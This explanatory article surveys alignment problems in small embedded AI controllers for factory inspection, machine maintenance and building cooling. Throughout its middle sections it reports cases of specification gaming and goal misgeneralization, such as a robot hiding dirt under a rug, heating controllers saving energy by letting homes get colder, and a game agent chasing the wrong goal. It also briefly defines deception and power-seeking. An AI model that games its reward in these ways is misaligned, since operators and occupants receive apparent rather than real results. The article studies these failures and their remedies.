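# Which alignment problems remain when AI is millions of small embedded controllers

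## Small AI controllers and the alignment problems that could affect them

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Most of the literature concerns large general-purpose systems, such as language models that write code, operate other software and carry out long tasks. But much of the AI in industry consists of small models inside cameras, machines, vehicles and buildings. Each does one job, such as checking a part, predicting a breakdown or setting a valve.

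Engineers call this edge AI because the model runs on the device that collects the data, not in a distant data centre. An embedded controller is a small model that runs in or beside a machine, reads sensors, and outputs a judgement or a command for one task. The term also covers vision and maintenance models. A camera that flags defects does not strictly control anything, but its output feeds the same machinery as a valve command. A fleet is all the devices that run the same model or take updates from the same operator.

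### From a sensor reading to an action

*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case, a factory where a camera system replaced manual inspection of disposable gas lighters. A high-resolution camera photographs each lighter on the line. A neural network takes the image as a grid of numbers and outputs the position of any misaligned part, surface crack or assembly fault. In a typical installation, ordinary code then compares the network's confidence with a threshold and either rejects the part or lets it through. The calculation starts afresh for each lighter.

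A model that predicts bearing failure works on a slower loop, in which a maintenance planner reads its output and decides whether to book a repair. Bearings let a shaft turn with little friction, and wear in them changes how the machine vibrates, so the model takes in a stretch of vibration readings and outputs a fault type or a forecast of failure. Chigullapally and colleagues cite one such network for rotating machinery that reached 99.98% accuracy on one test set and 98% on another, though it would probably do worse in a noisy plant. They also cite a model for industrial presses, where a person again decides whether to act on the output. Engineers trained it on three years of readings such as oil level, pressure and motor speed, and it predicted failures up to a month ahead.

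*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for controlling hotel cooling valves on a five-minute cycle. A program collects temperatures, humidity, the valve's position and the weather. One small network forecasts each cooling unit's next temperature, and another turns 21 input values into a valve opening between 0 and 100%. Fixed code then keeps the command within ten percentage points of the last one. The command would then go to the building's management system, but so far the controller has run only in shadow mode, which means the system logs its commands without carrying them out.

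*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) points out that the chain from sensor to controller to valve to room temperature stays the same whichever algorithm the controller uses. A learned model replaces a formula or adjusts one.

### Size, memory and learning after installation

The models can be tiny. The temperature forecaster in the hotel system has about 14,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At four bytes each, they would take up about 56 kilobytes. According to Derek Molloy's *From TinyML to Tiny Language Models*, Google engineers fitted a useful network for spotting a spoken phrase into tens of kilobytes, and MIT researchers later got image recognition, at reduced resolution and accuracy, onto a microcontroller. Engineers often shrink models this much by quantization, which stores each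 parameter in fewer bits, and pruning, which deletes parts of the network that contribute little. Some embedded models have much more memory available. The hotel system runs on a gateway computer with 15 gigabytes.

These controllers also store little information about the past. A camera model that processes one image at a time needs no data from the previous one. A bearing model has only its window of readings. The hotel's valve network keeps a compressed summary of the last twenty steps, which cover an hour and forty minutes. The forecaster keeps averages for each sensor by time of day, weighted over about three days.

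Most learned controllers for heating and cooling stop learning once they are deployed outside the simulator. Ali and colleagues describe the usual pattern as training beforehand, freezing at deployment and retraining from the cloud. In their own system, by contrast, the forecaster adjusts its parameters once per cycle, and the second version of the valve controller retrains each night on the building's records. A frozen model may have to last for years. Tan and Hoffmann (2026) write in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* that industrial customers expect hardware and software to run reliably for five to ten years or more.

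A language-model agent is a much larger model that software runs in a loop, so that it can take many steps towards a goal someone has described in words. Ali and colleagues list the marks of such agents as perception, memory, planning, tool use, reflection and governance. An embedded controller has perception and sometimes a short memory. It has no tools beyond its one output, and usually no channel through which anyone could hand it a different task. (Eric Drexler has argued that even very advanced AI could take the form of many bounded services instead of one general agent.)

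Several alignment problems depend on planning, which means representing future actions and their results internally and choosing between them before acting. The valve network maps its current inputs to an opening in a single pass, which takes about six milliseconds. Training may have shaped that mapping to account for later consequences, but the device does not compare possible futures. Some small controllers do plan. Under model predictive control, which engineers have tested in buildings for years, the controller uses a mathematical model of the building to work out the best series of actions over the coming hours, carries out the first one and then repeats the calculation. It plans only over the variables that an engineer put into the model.

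### How many there are, and what they do

IoT Analytics' *State of Enterprise IoT* (2026) counts 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025, of which about 9.5 billion (45%) were enterprise connections. The count far overstates the number of embedded controllers because it includes devices that don't run a model. It also leaves out controllers that work without a network.

Chip sales are a closer measure. ABI Research's *TinyML AI Chipset Shipments to Top 4.1 Billion by 2031* forecasts 37% annual growth in shipments of chips for very small AI models, excluding personal and work devices. Working back from 4.1 billion in 2031 at that rate gives roughly 850 million chips in 2026. These are forecasts of chip sales, not counts of models in use, and such forecasts vary. An older one, ABI Research's *Shipments for TinyML Devices by Use Case*, expected about 3.5 billion devices a year as early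 as 2027, though perhaps on a broader definition. Still, "millions" seems conservative. A single company's fleet can also be large. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 breach at the security company Verkada that exposed 150,000 customer cameras with AI running on the device.

Most of these models probably classify or forecast rather than control anything directly, though the evidence is indirect. The older ABI forecast divides its devices into 1.8 billion for audio, 1.2 billion for sensing the surroundings and 453 million for vision, and has no category for control. Where machines do need control, simple formulas still dominate. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe PID control as the most widely adopted kind in industry. A PID controller calculates its correction from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change,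 and it does not learn. *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control?*, by Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, reports that traditional building controls typically rely on simple rules and fixed schedules, and that predictive control has won few customers after three decades of research.

Learned control usually means reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. At each step the controller receives a description of the situation and outputs an action, and a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour, returns a number. Training adjusts the controller so that actions with good long-run totals become more likely. The total usually discounts later rewards:

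$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. The hotel system uses 0.98 with five-minute steps, so training gives a reward four hours later about 38% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward a day later about 0.3%. Trial and error on real equipment is slow and can do damage, so engineers mostly train in a simulation first, but no simulation matches the real machine exactly. The camera and bearing models typically learn instead from past examples with known answers, using a loss function that measures how far each output is from the right one.

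Wang and Hong (2020) found in *Reinforcement learning for building controls* that only 11% of the reinforcement learning work they reviewed had moved beyond simulation to real buildings. This is the figure people usually quote for buildings, and reviews still repeat it in 2026. But the review was published in July 2020, so the research it covers is more than six years old.

Of two newer figures, one is higher and one is lower. *Reinforcement learning for HVAC control in intelligent buildings*, which covers heating and cooling studies published since 2019, gives 23%. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, found 16 field papers on reinforcement learning and 638 non-field papers, which puts the share at about 2.4%. The gap probably has more to do with how papers were counted than with progress.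 A broad keyword search, like the one used for the 2.4% figure, picks up every simulation paper, while a review that selects studies for close reading may include relatively more field tests. The three figures are therefore not good evidence of a trend.

They also count research papers, not products. Kannari, Wessberg and colleagues conclude in *Reinforcement learning for control and optimization of real buildings* (2025) that commercial AI products for buildings exist, even though real-world studies are hard to find. Some field tests go reasonably well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), a controller trained only in simulation was used in a real home with no further training. It kept most rooms comfortable, with small lapses in one zone, and the researchers attributed much of the mismatch with the simulation to heat from the sun.

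The premise therefore holds, except that most embedded AI resembles the camera and the bearing model rather than the valve controller. Systems like the valve controller are a minority, but they deserve disproportionate attention because their output can move machinery with no person in between.

### The alignment problems and what each one requires

A **misspecified objective** is a reward or loss that gives a good score to behaviour its designers did not want. For example, if a cooling controller were rewarded only for using less energy, it would score best by leaving the valve shut.

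**Goal misgeneralization** happens when a model stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Suppose a controller is trained in buildings where the air at the sensor is always as warm as the air in the room. In a building where the sensor hangs beside a vent, it may hold the air at the vent at exactly 22 degrees while the room gets too hot for the guests. This can happen even if the reward was sensible, because controlling the temperature at the sensor and controlling it in the room had the same effect during training.

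**Deception** means causing an overseer to believe something false because that serves the system's own goal. A broken sensor that wrongly reports a healthy bearing also misleads people, but it doesn't do so to serve a goal.

**Power-seeking** is the pursuit of resources, access or protection from shutdown because these help with almost any goal. It is a concern because a capable system could start doing this without anyone asking it to.

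The **oversight problem** is that people have trouble checking, correcting or stopping a system when its decisions are too fast, too numerous or too hard to judge.

These problems do not all require the same conditions, so a small model can be checked for each one separately.

| Problem | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Misspecified objective | A formula that scores behaviour; a gap between the formula and what operators want; a model able to find behaviour inside that gap |
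| Goal misgeneralization | A model that acts towards a goal; two goals that looked the same in training; new conditions that separate them without destroying the model's competence |
| Deception | A goal that a false belief would serve; some representation of an overseer and of what the overseer believes; an output that can change that belief |
| Power-seeking | Planning far enough ahead for resources to pay off; available actions that gain resources or prevent shutdown |
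| Oversight problem | People responsible for the system; more decisions, or faster or more obscure ones, than they can check; errors that matter |

Each row can be applied by checking the camera, the bearing model and the valve controller for every item it lists. If an item is missing, the problem cannot occur in that device in that form. This is a stronger result than a clean safety record, which might only mean that the right circumstances have not come up yet. If every item is present, the problem is possible, and the next step is to find out how often it occurs and how much harm it does. The oversight row includes no items inside the model, so even a fleet of plain thermostats could meet its conditions.

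This method can go wrong because an ingredient missing from a single device may exist elsewhere, for instance in the large AI model that designs and updates the small ones, or in the combined behaviour of thousands of devices on one power grid. Checking each device on its own would miss both.

The lists are also open to dispute, especially the one for deception. Natural selection gave hoverflies wasp-like stripes because the stripes fool birds, even though hoverflies have no idea what birds believe. Training is also a kind of selection, so it could in principle favour outputs that mislead an inspector, even in a model far too small to represent an inspector. Whether to call that deception is partly a matter of definition, but a factory would have to deal with the misleading outputs either way.

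## Rewards that leave out part of what operators want

A model can exploit a misspecified objective without being general or intelligent. The cooling controller whose reward counts only energy can learn to shut its valve without any concept of energy or guests. It only has to shut the valve often enough during training for the higher reward to reinforce that action.

### How little it takes

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or it can put a rug over the dirt. The reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts squares that don't look dirty, including those covered by a rug. Osei trained a network of about 34,000 parameters on that reward. After 500 practice episodes, the robot scored 23 out of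 a possible 24 and delivered no dirt to the bin. Exploiting this reward doesn't require learning, since a hand-written rule that covers any dirt the robot lands on scored the full 24.

Sometimes a reward measures something close to what operators want, but not the same. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a traffic controller that is rewarded for the mean speed of all vehicles, although the aim is a short mean commute. The controller could speed up the highway by holding cars back at a ramp, which would make the waiting drivers late.

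An agent with a good reward can still behave badly if it has had too little training. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a simple learning agent that moves around a grid with pits. When the reward for falling into a pit is 20, the best policy is to walk into the nearest one, and the agent learned to do so in all ten training runs. When the reward is 5, the best policy is to avoid the pits, but an agent with too little training walked into them anyway. The two agents behave identically, but the first needs a different reward and the second needs more training. An operator can tell these cases apart only by working out the best policy independently, which is easy for a small grid but hard for the controllers in a hotel.

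*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people care about several attributes, the score covers only some of them, and all of them compete for limited resources. The paper proves that if optimization settles at a fixed point, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its minimum. For example, if the score leaves out comfort and the building's comfort is still above its minimum, the system can give up a little comfort and use the freed resources to improve something the score does count. That would raise the score, so the system had not yet settled.

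The proof assumes that such a trade is always available and that optimization continues until nothing is left to gain. Real controllers often stop earlier, because training ends or because the equipment can't make the trade. The result also doesn't establish how bad the minimum is. For a cooling valve, the minimum is the temperature the room reaches with no cooling.

This kind of failure is unpleasant, but the harm is bounded. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known examples are benign and that people can typically fix them by changing the objective. In their model, catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence in a complex environment, while simple or random behaviour is safe. A controller with one output between 0 and 100% is near the simple, safe end. The harm it can do depends mostly on what the valve cools, and is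 greater for a store of medicines than for a hotel lobby.

The loss functions for the camera and the bearing model can also be misspecified. If one lighter in 200 has a fault and the loss counts every mistake equally, a network that passes every lighter is right 99.5% of the time. The factory would rather catch the faults and put up with some false alarms. Engineers know this problem well and often give the rare class more weight.

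### The hotel controller's reward

The hotel valve controller that Ali and colleagues described in November 2026 is a useful case because its designers saw one such gap and closed it. Its inputs include temperatures, humidity, energy use, the valve's actual position, its own recent commands, the target temperature, the time and the weather. They also include a hint from an ordinary PID controller. Every five minutes the reward function combines four terms:

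$$R = w_c\,C + w_e\,S - M - V$$

The comfort score $C$ is 0 while the measured temperature is within half a degree of the target. It falls to −1 at two degrees from the target and goes no lower. The energy score $S$ depends on energy use $E$ and a target $T$. When $E$ is above $T$, $S$ is $-\alpha(E-T)$, where $\alpha$ is 1.5 for most units and 2.5 for air-handling units, the large machines that cool and circulate air. $M$ is a penalty for moving the valve, proportional to the size of the move, and $V$ is a penalty for holding it open, proportional to how far it is open. The comfort weight $w_c$ is 0.4 and the energy weight $w_e$ is 0.6, except that fan-coil units, the small coolers in individual rooms, have no energy term.

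Below the energy target, the formula has room for a bonus of $\beta(T-E)$, and the designers set $\beta$ to zero. They reasoned that a bonus would let a closed valve earn reward while comfort collapsed. The arithmetic supports them. Let $b$ be the bonus that a shut valve would earn, and ignore the two valve terms. In a space at least two degrees too hot, the comfort score is −1, so

$$R_{\text{shut}} = 0.4\times(-1) + 0.6\,b = -0.4 + 0.6\,b$$

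Perfect comfort at exactly the target energy use scores 0, so keeping the valve shut scores higher once $b$ exceeds 2/3. At $b=1$, a shut valve scores 0.2 every five minutes. With a discount factor of 0.98, a constant reward that continues forever adds up to 50 times its size, so the overheated space would be worth 10 in total and the comfortable one 0. With no bonus, the overheated space would be worth −20.

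A bonus smaller than 2/3 would still do some damage. The comfort score stays at 0 until the temperature has drifted half a degree, so any bonus would reward the controller for shutting the valve until then.

Even with $\beta$ set to zero, the penalty for using too much energy can make shutting the valve score higher than keeping the space comfortable. With $\alpha$ at 1.5, perfect comfort scores $-0.9(E-T)$, which is worse than the −0.4 for an overheated space once energy use $E$ exceeds the target $T$ by more than 0.44 in the formula's own units, or 0.27 for air-handling units. The designers appear to have set the target at the fifth percentile of each unit's recorded use while running, so ordinary operation would nearly always exceed it. Whether the excess is large enough to matter depends on how they scaled the energy reading.

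The comfort term is the same for any space more than two degrees too hot, so it doesn't favor a space three degrees too hot over one eight degrees too hot. In one simulated run, the controller spent between 11% and 51% of its steps in that range. The reward also has no term for humidity, which a guest might well notice, even though humidity is among the controller's inputs and a cold coil dries the air as well as cooling it.

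### The hotel's first simulator and the shadow trial

A sensible reward can still produce bad behaviour if the simulator is wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly distinguishes flawed rewards from flawed training environments, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The two need different fixes, because changing the reward does not correct errors in the simulator's physics.

Ali and colleagues had no physics simulator and no permission to experiment on the hotel's guests, so they built a simulator from the building's records. Given a situation and a valve position, it looked up the seven most similar recorded moments and predicted the same change that had followed them. But the existing controller had opened the valves because rooms were hot, so the records often paired open valves with hot rooms. For some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation and missed the cooling that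 an open valve causes. For most units, the valve had no effect on temperature.

The simulator also predicted that energy use would fall as the valve opened on 26 of the 45 units checked, although the two rose together in the raw data, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.97. A controller trained in the simulator could learn that opening the valve saves energy, whatever the weights in its reward. The researchers added a correction that forced energy to respond in the right direction, which cut the error over six hours to about a sixth. They later abandoned the simulator and trained the second version on the building's records alone.

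The first version has been in a shadow trial on 104 units at one of the hotels since 19 September 2026. Its commands follow room temperature in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.55, but they tend to jump between extremes on the fan-coil units, which it never trained on. The trial has no energy readings because of a broken meter. An earlier test on one unit, run only in the simulator, cut comfort violations from 57.4% to 42.3% and energy use to 90.2% of the historical level.

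Shadow mode is also a weak test of a reward because the controller's choices are not carried out, so a bad decision to shut a valve never changes the temperature of a real room. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that only an active trial can show whether the controller does better than the existing one.

### A factory heating network in Darmstadt

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that ran the actual heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a boiler makes heat alone. A storage tank lets the factory generate electricity when prices are favourable and use the heat later.

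Every three minutes, the controller chose one of three settings for each of the four devices. Its reward combined the cost of electricity, gas and maintenance with penalties for temperature errors, starting machines and stopping them too soon. The researchers set the weights using the factory's existing rule-based controller as a reference.

The two controllers compare as follows:

| Measure | Better if | Rules, 90 simulated days | Learned, 90 simulated days | Rules, 3 real days | Learned, 3 real days |
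|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | lower | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (°C) | lower | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | higher | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Wear, as average run time (hours) | higher | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | lower | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | higher | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

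In simulation, the learned controller was cheaper and cleaner than the rule-based one and better at keeping the water hot. However, it ran the machines for much shorter periods, which wears them out faster. The reward penalized each start, but the controller evidently gained more reward elsewhere than it lost to these penalties. In the real factory, it did worse than the rule-based controller on everything except emissions.

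The controller also kept the storage tank permanently active, switching often between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. This made the temperature more stable but did not take advantage of changing electricity prices.

Lademann and colleagues offer three explanations for the habit. The controller had no forecasts, so it could not anticipate a good time to generate. The reward's weights, together with the delay before savings arrive, may have put too little emphasis on long-term cost. The discount factor may also have made future rewards count for too little. They don't report the discount factor, but small differences in it have large effects. A day is 480 three-minute steps, so a factor of 0.99 would give tomorrow's saving 0.8% of the weight of an immediate one, while 0.999 would give it 62%.

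Only the last two explanations concern the objective. The missing forecasts would have hampered the controller even with a perfect reward. The habit appeared in the simulation as well as in the factory, so simulator error probably isn't its main cause.

Simulator error is a better explanation for the drop in performance between the two. Even after calibration on real data, the simulator's totals over two days were off by 6% for electrical energy and 5% for gas. Several of the calibrated values had also reached the limits the researchers allowed, which suggests that the model was missing something or that some measurements were wrong.

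The real-world comparison also has weaknesses. The researchers could reproduce the heat demand and the production schedule, but the two trials began from different states. A tank that starts hot makes the first hours easier, so the total rewards of −95 and −297 are not strictly comparable. The other measures are less sensitive to the starting point, and a temperature shortfall three times as large is hard to dismiss, although each controller ran for only three days.

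### A home that saved energy partly by getting colder

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) let a learned controller adjust the thermostat of a heat pump in an occupied house in Indiana for a month. They tested a predictive controller in the same house for another month. After correcting for the weather, they found that the learned controller used 20.9% less energy than the ordinary thermostat, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 38.3%.

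However, the house was colder under the learned controller, averaging 18.3 °C compared with 19.9 °C under the ordinary thermostat. The occupants' schedule of preferred temperatures averaged 19.5 °C. When the researchers ran a second comparison that did not count savings from letting the house cool down, the learned controller's saving fell to 8.0%, with an interval from 4.1% to 11.9%. So more than half of the original saving seems to have come from keeping the house colder. The predictive controller's saving fell less, from 18.1% to 11.3%. Occupants reported discomfort three times under the learned controller.

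The researchers partly blame the weight that the reward gave to comfort, but that weight looks high enough, although they had set it by hand. The reward deducted $3 for each degree-hour away from the preferred temperature. That would have bought 20 kWh of electricity, and the house used about 80 kWh in total on one cold day.

The problem may be that this price affected behaviour only indirectly. The controller planned ahead using a separate internal cost function. It first learned this function by imitating the old thermostat, then adjusted it from the reward, usually once a day. The function's weight on temperature started near zero, jumped on the first day, and was still rising when the trial ended. The thermostat also had its own sensor in a different place and often stopped the heating early. A device can therefore optimize something other than its reward, even when the reward seems reasonable.

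This controller learned from the house's own records, without a simulator. Its internal model of the house was still wrong in places, and by the end it implied that sunshine cooled the building. The controller saved energy anyway, so energy savings are not much evidence that a controller's model is right.

### Limits in place of weights

When a reward is a weighted sum of energy use and discomfort, the weights implicitly set how much discomfort a unit of energy is worth. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that the ratio of the weights sets the trade-off between energy and comfort, and that weights which suit one building may not suit another. Designers mostly choose the weights by trial and error. A review cited in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) found that they had done so for 68 reward structures across 79 studies.

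Liebeskind and colleagues ran two learned controllers and one predictive controller in a simulated house in Brussels, using twelve comfort weights between 0.02 and 2. At the lowest weights the best policy was never to heat, which left the house about seven degrees outside its comfort range on average. The predictive controller, which does not learn from rewards, also never heated at these weights. It started heating only when the weight rose above roughly 0.07 to 0.11. At the highest weight the three controllers differed by at most 2% in energy use, so the choice of algorithm mattered much less than the choice of weight.

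The usual remedy is to make comfort a constraint instead of a term in the sum, so that the controller minimizes energy only among the actions that keep the room within bounds. Compared with the highest comfort weight, this cut comfort violations by 11% to 43%, but it raised energy use by 7% for the predictive controller and about 30% for the learned ones. The controllers still broke the bounds sometimes. A house that starts too cold cannot meet its limits immediately, so in practice all three controllers implemented the constraint as a very large weight.

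A constraint on a command is stronger than one on a temperature, because a controller can guarantee that it will never issue a forbidden command but can only predict whether a future sensor reading will stay within bounds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes field experiments by Luo and colleagues that used both kinds of constraint on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. If the controller finds no safe action, it hands control back to the building's existing system.

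Another option is to let users set a discomfort budget. In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026), Shi and Jones measure discomfort in kelvin-hours, where one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort range for one hour. The user chooses an acceptable average, and the controller tries to stay within it. In an occupied home, discomfort stayed close to or below the budget. A building manager can judge whether a number of kelvin-hours is acceptable much more easily than whether a weight of 0.3 is.

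All of these methods require someone to specify what needs protecting. Osei's cleaning robot stopped covering dirt with rugs after Osei added a penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode with dirt still on board. It then delivered two of the four pieces of dirt. Osei also added demonstrations of honest cleaning to the training, so the penalty may not explain all of the change. The penalty measured exactly what the reward left out, because each piece of dirt that stopped registering on the sensor was either covered, delivered or still in the robot. Osei had designed this gap in the reward and knew every way the robot could exploit it.

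Nobody has a complete list of what a hotel's operators want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the objective at intervals as its effects become visible. They show that in theory this can keep improving results where a fixed objective eventually makes them worse. For a small controller, the revision could be as simple as adding a humidity limit after guests complain.

### Measuring results independently

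Operators have to notice that something has gone wrong before they can revise the objective, and the reward is a poor guide to that. The rug-covering robot, for example, had an almost perfect score. Ali and colleagues adopt the principle of verifying savings with "an instrument the system cannot touch."

In this design, a separate statistical model predicts how much energy the hotel would have used under its old controls, given the day's weather. The model is fitted only to days when the old controls were running, and it takes no signals from the valve controller. The saving is the prediction minus the reading on the building's energy meter. The valve controller can lower the reading by using less energy, but it cannot change the prediction.

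The prediction can still be wrong. Over one 46-day test it matched the hotel's total energy use to within 0.07%, but in an earlier 43-day check it was off by nearly 8%, because the building's energy use had changed from the year before. An error that size could hide a real saving or make it look as if there was one when there wasn't. Because energy use also varies from day to day, Ali and colleagues estimate that a 10% saving would take about four weeks to confirm even roughly, and a 5% saving about four months. They plan to alternate days between the old and new controllers during the active trial.

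An energy meter also measures only energy. In the Indiana house, it would have confirmed the 20.9% saving, but a thermometer and the occupants' complaints were needed to show how much of that saving came from a colder house.

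## Vision and control models that learn the wrong cue or goal

A model can learn the wrong rule even when its reward or labels are correct, because several rules may work equally well on the training examples. These rules lead to different behavior only under distribution shift, when the conditions in use differ from those in training. The shift could be a new lamp over the production line, a bearing from another supplier or a building with its sensor in an odd place.

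### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform video game with randomly generated levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to play it. The agent starts on the left and must get past monsters and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers placed it randomly. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin too and continued to the end.

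The reward was correct throughout, but going right and going to the coin earned the same points in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. In a test with a permeable end wall, the agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached it.

A coin often lies in the agent's path, so an agent that ignores coins still collects many of them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and holes. Their company's method reached 71.7%, after a person picked the right goal from two candidates.

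More varied training helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. The share needed varies by task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese somewhere else. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

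They also prove that a few counterexamples may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes has the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner does perfectly in the other mazes, so its average score is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average score can therefore produce this mouse.

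The proposed remedy is to train more on the mazes where the agent's score falls furthest below the best achievable one. A mouse that always goes to the corner does worst where the cheese is elsewhere, so those mazes come up more often. In the corner game, this worked even when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese elsewhere. But the method depends on a good estimate of the best achievable score, and in a harder game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training. To use this method for a building controller, engineers would need a simulator that can produce unusual buildings and a reward that is still correct in them.

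In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever it was uncertain about its next move. This improved results, but the agent mostly requested help at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. Requesting help at random moments worked better. The network's internal state apparently did not represent the coin, so a coin in the wrong place did not raise the agent's uncertainty. A confidence threshold on an inspection camera could fail for the same reason.

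### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of what a system does. On one, the system is an agent acting to maximize some reward function $R$. On the other, it is a device following some fixed rule $d$ that isn't aimed at anything. For a sequence of situations and actions $\tau$, the two explanations give the probabilities

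$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

where $\eta$ is the weight that each reward function or rule gets in advance. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little reward in the new conditions and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location came out as an agent with a probability of 99.99%. A policy that got stuck when its starting point moved came out at 7%. Outside such small worlds the sums quickly become impossible to compute, and it is hard to choose the weights.

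*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) instead uses three conditions, all applied in the new setting: the model is capable of achieving the intended goal, its behaviour does not fit that goal, and its behaviour fits some other goal. A model counts as capable if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

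This definition covers any kind of learning, while Langosco and colleagues' definition requires a reward function and a sequence of actions. For example, Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknowns and then calculated the answer. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

The capability condition also rules out cases where the model could not have done the right thing. The cooling controller described earlier keeps the air beside a vent at 22 degrees while the room overheats. If another of its inputs reflects the room's temperature, a little retraining could fix it, and Shah and colleagues' definition applies. If none does, retraining won't help, and the building needs another sensor.

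Langosco and colleagues' definition has no such condition, but it requires low reward. The hotel's reward scores comfort from the measured temperature, so a controller that kept the air at the sensor on target would earn the full comfort reward. The problem would therefore be a misspecified objective, not goal misgeneralization. The same behavior would count as goal misgeneralization if the reward used the room's true temperature, which a simulator can supply.

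### Which failures can happen to which device

A model can fail in new conditions by losing its competence, relying on a shortcut, or competently pursuing an unintended goal. A shortcut is a feature that predicted the right answer in training but does not cause it.

A model that relies on a shortcut often performs badly when the shortcut is removed. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that easily beat its opponent at the video game Pong, but could not return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent's paddle. That paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights had a correlation of 99.6%, so the agent could track the paddle instead of the ball. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, kept playing well but pursued the wrong goal.

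| Device | Loses competence | Relies on a shortcut | Competently pursues another goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Scores lighters almost at random when the image is blurred | Judges lighters by the lighting | Only on a broad definition of "goal" |
| Bearing model | Confuses fault types on an unfamiliar machine | Recognizes individual bearings instead of faults | Only on a broad definition of "goal" |
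| Valve controller | Jumps between extremes on a type of unit it never trained on | Uses the time of day in place of the heat that guests give off | Keeps the air at the sensor on target, but not the room |

The hotel controller already showed the jumping in its shadow trial. The Darmstadt controller's drop in performance between simulation and factory was probably also a loss of competence.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization broadly. Under their definition, a camera that sorts lighters by brightness has misgeneralized its goal, because it competently finds dim images and a little retraining might get it to find cracks. The objection is that this definition excludes very little, since almost any consistent pattern of mistakes amounts to success at some other task. Langosco and colleagues link capabilities to an understanding of how the environment works and goals to the reward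 function, but they note that the two are hard to separate in models that learn from labelled examples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly distinguish shortcut reward functions from shortcut policies.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test of an agent's aims, which is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. With a coin directly in front of it, the standard CoinRun agent still heads for the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its aim. An agent trained on varied levels does not head for the end in that situation. A valve controller also changes its behaviour, because it stops cooling when the sensor reaches the target without its help. A camera does not, because it gives the same image the same label whatever happens to the lighter afterwards.

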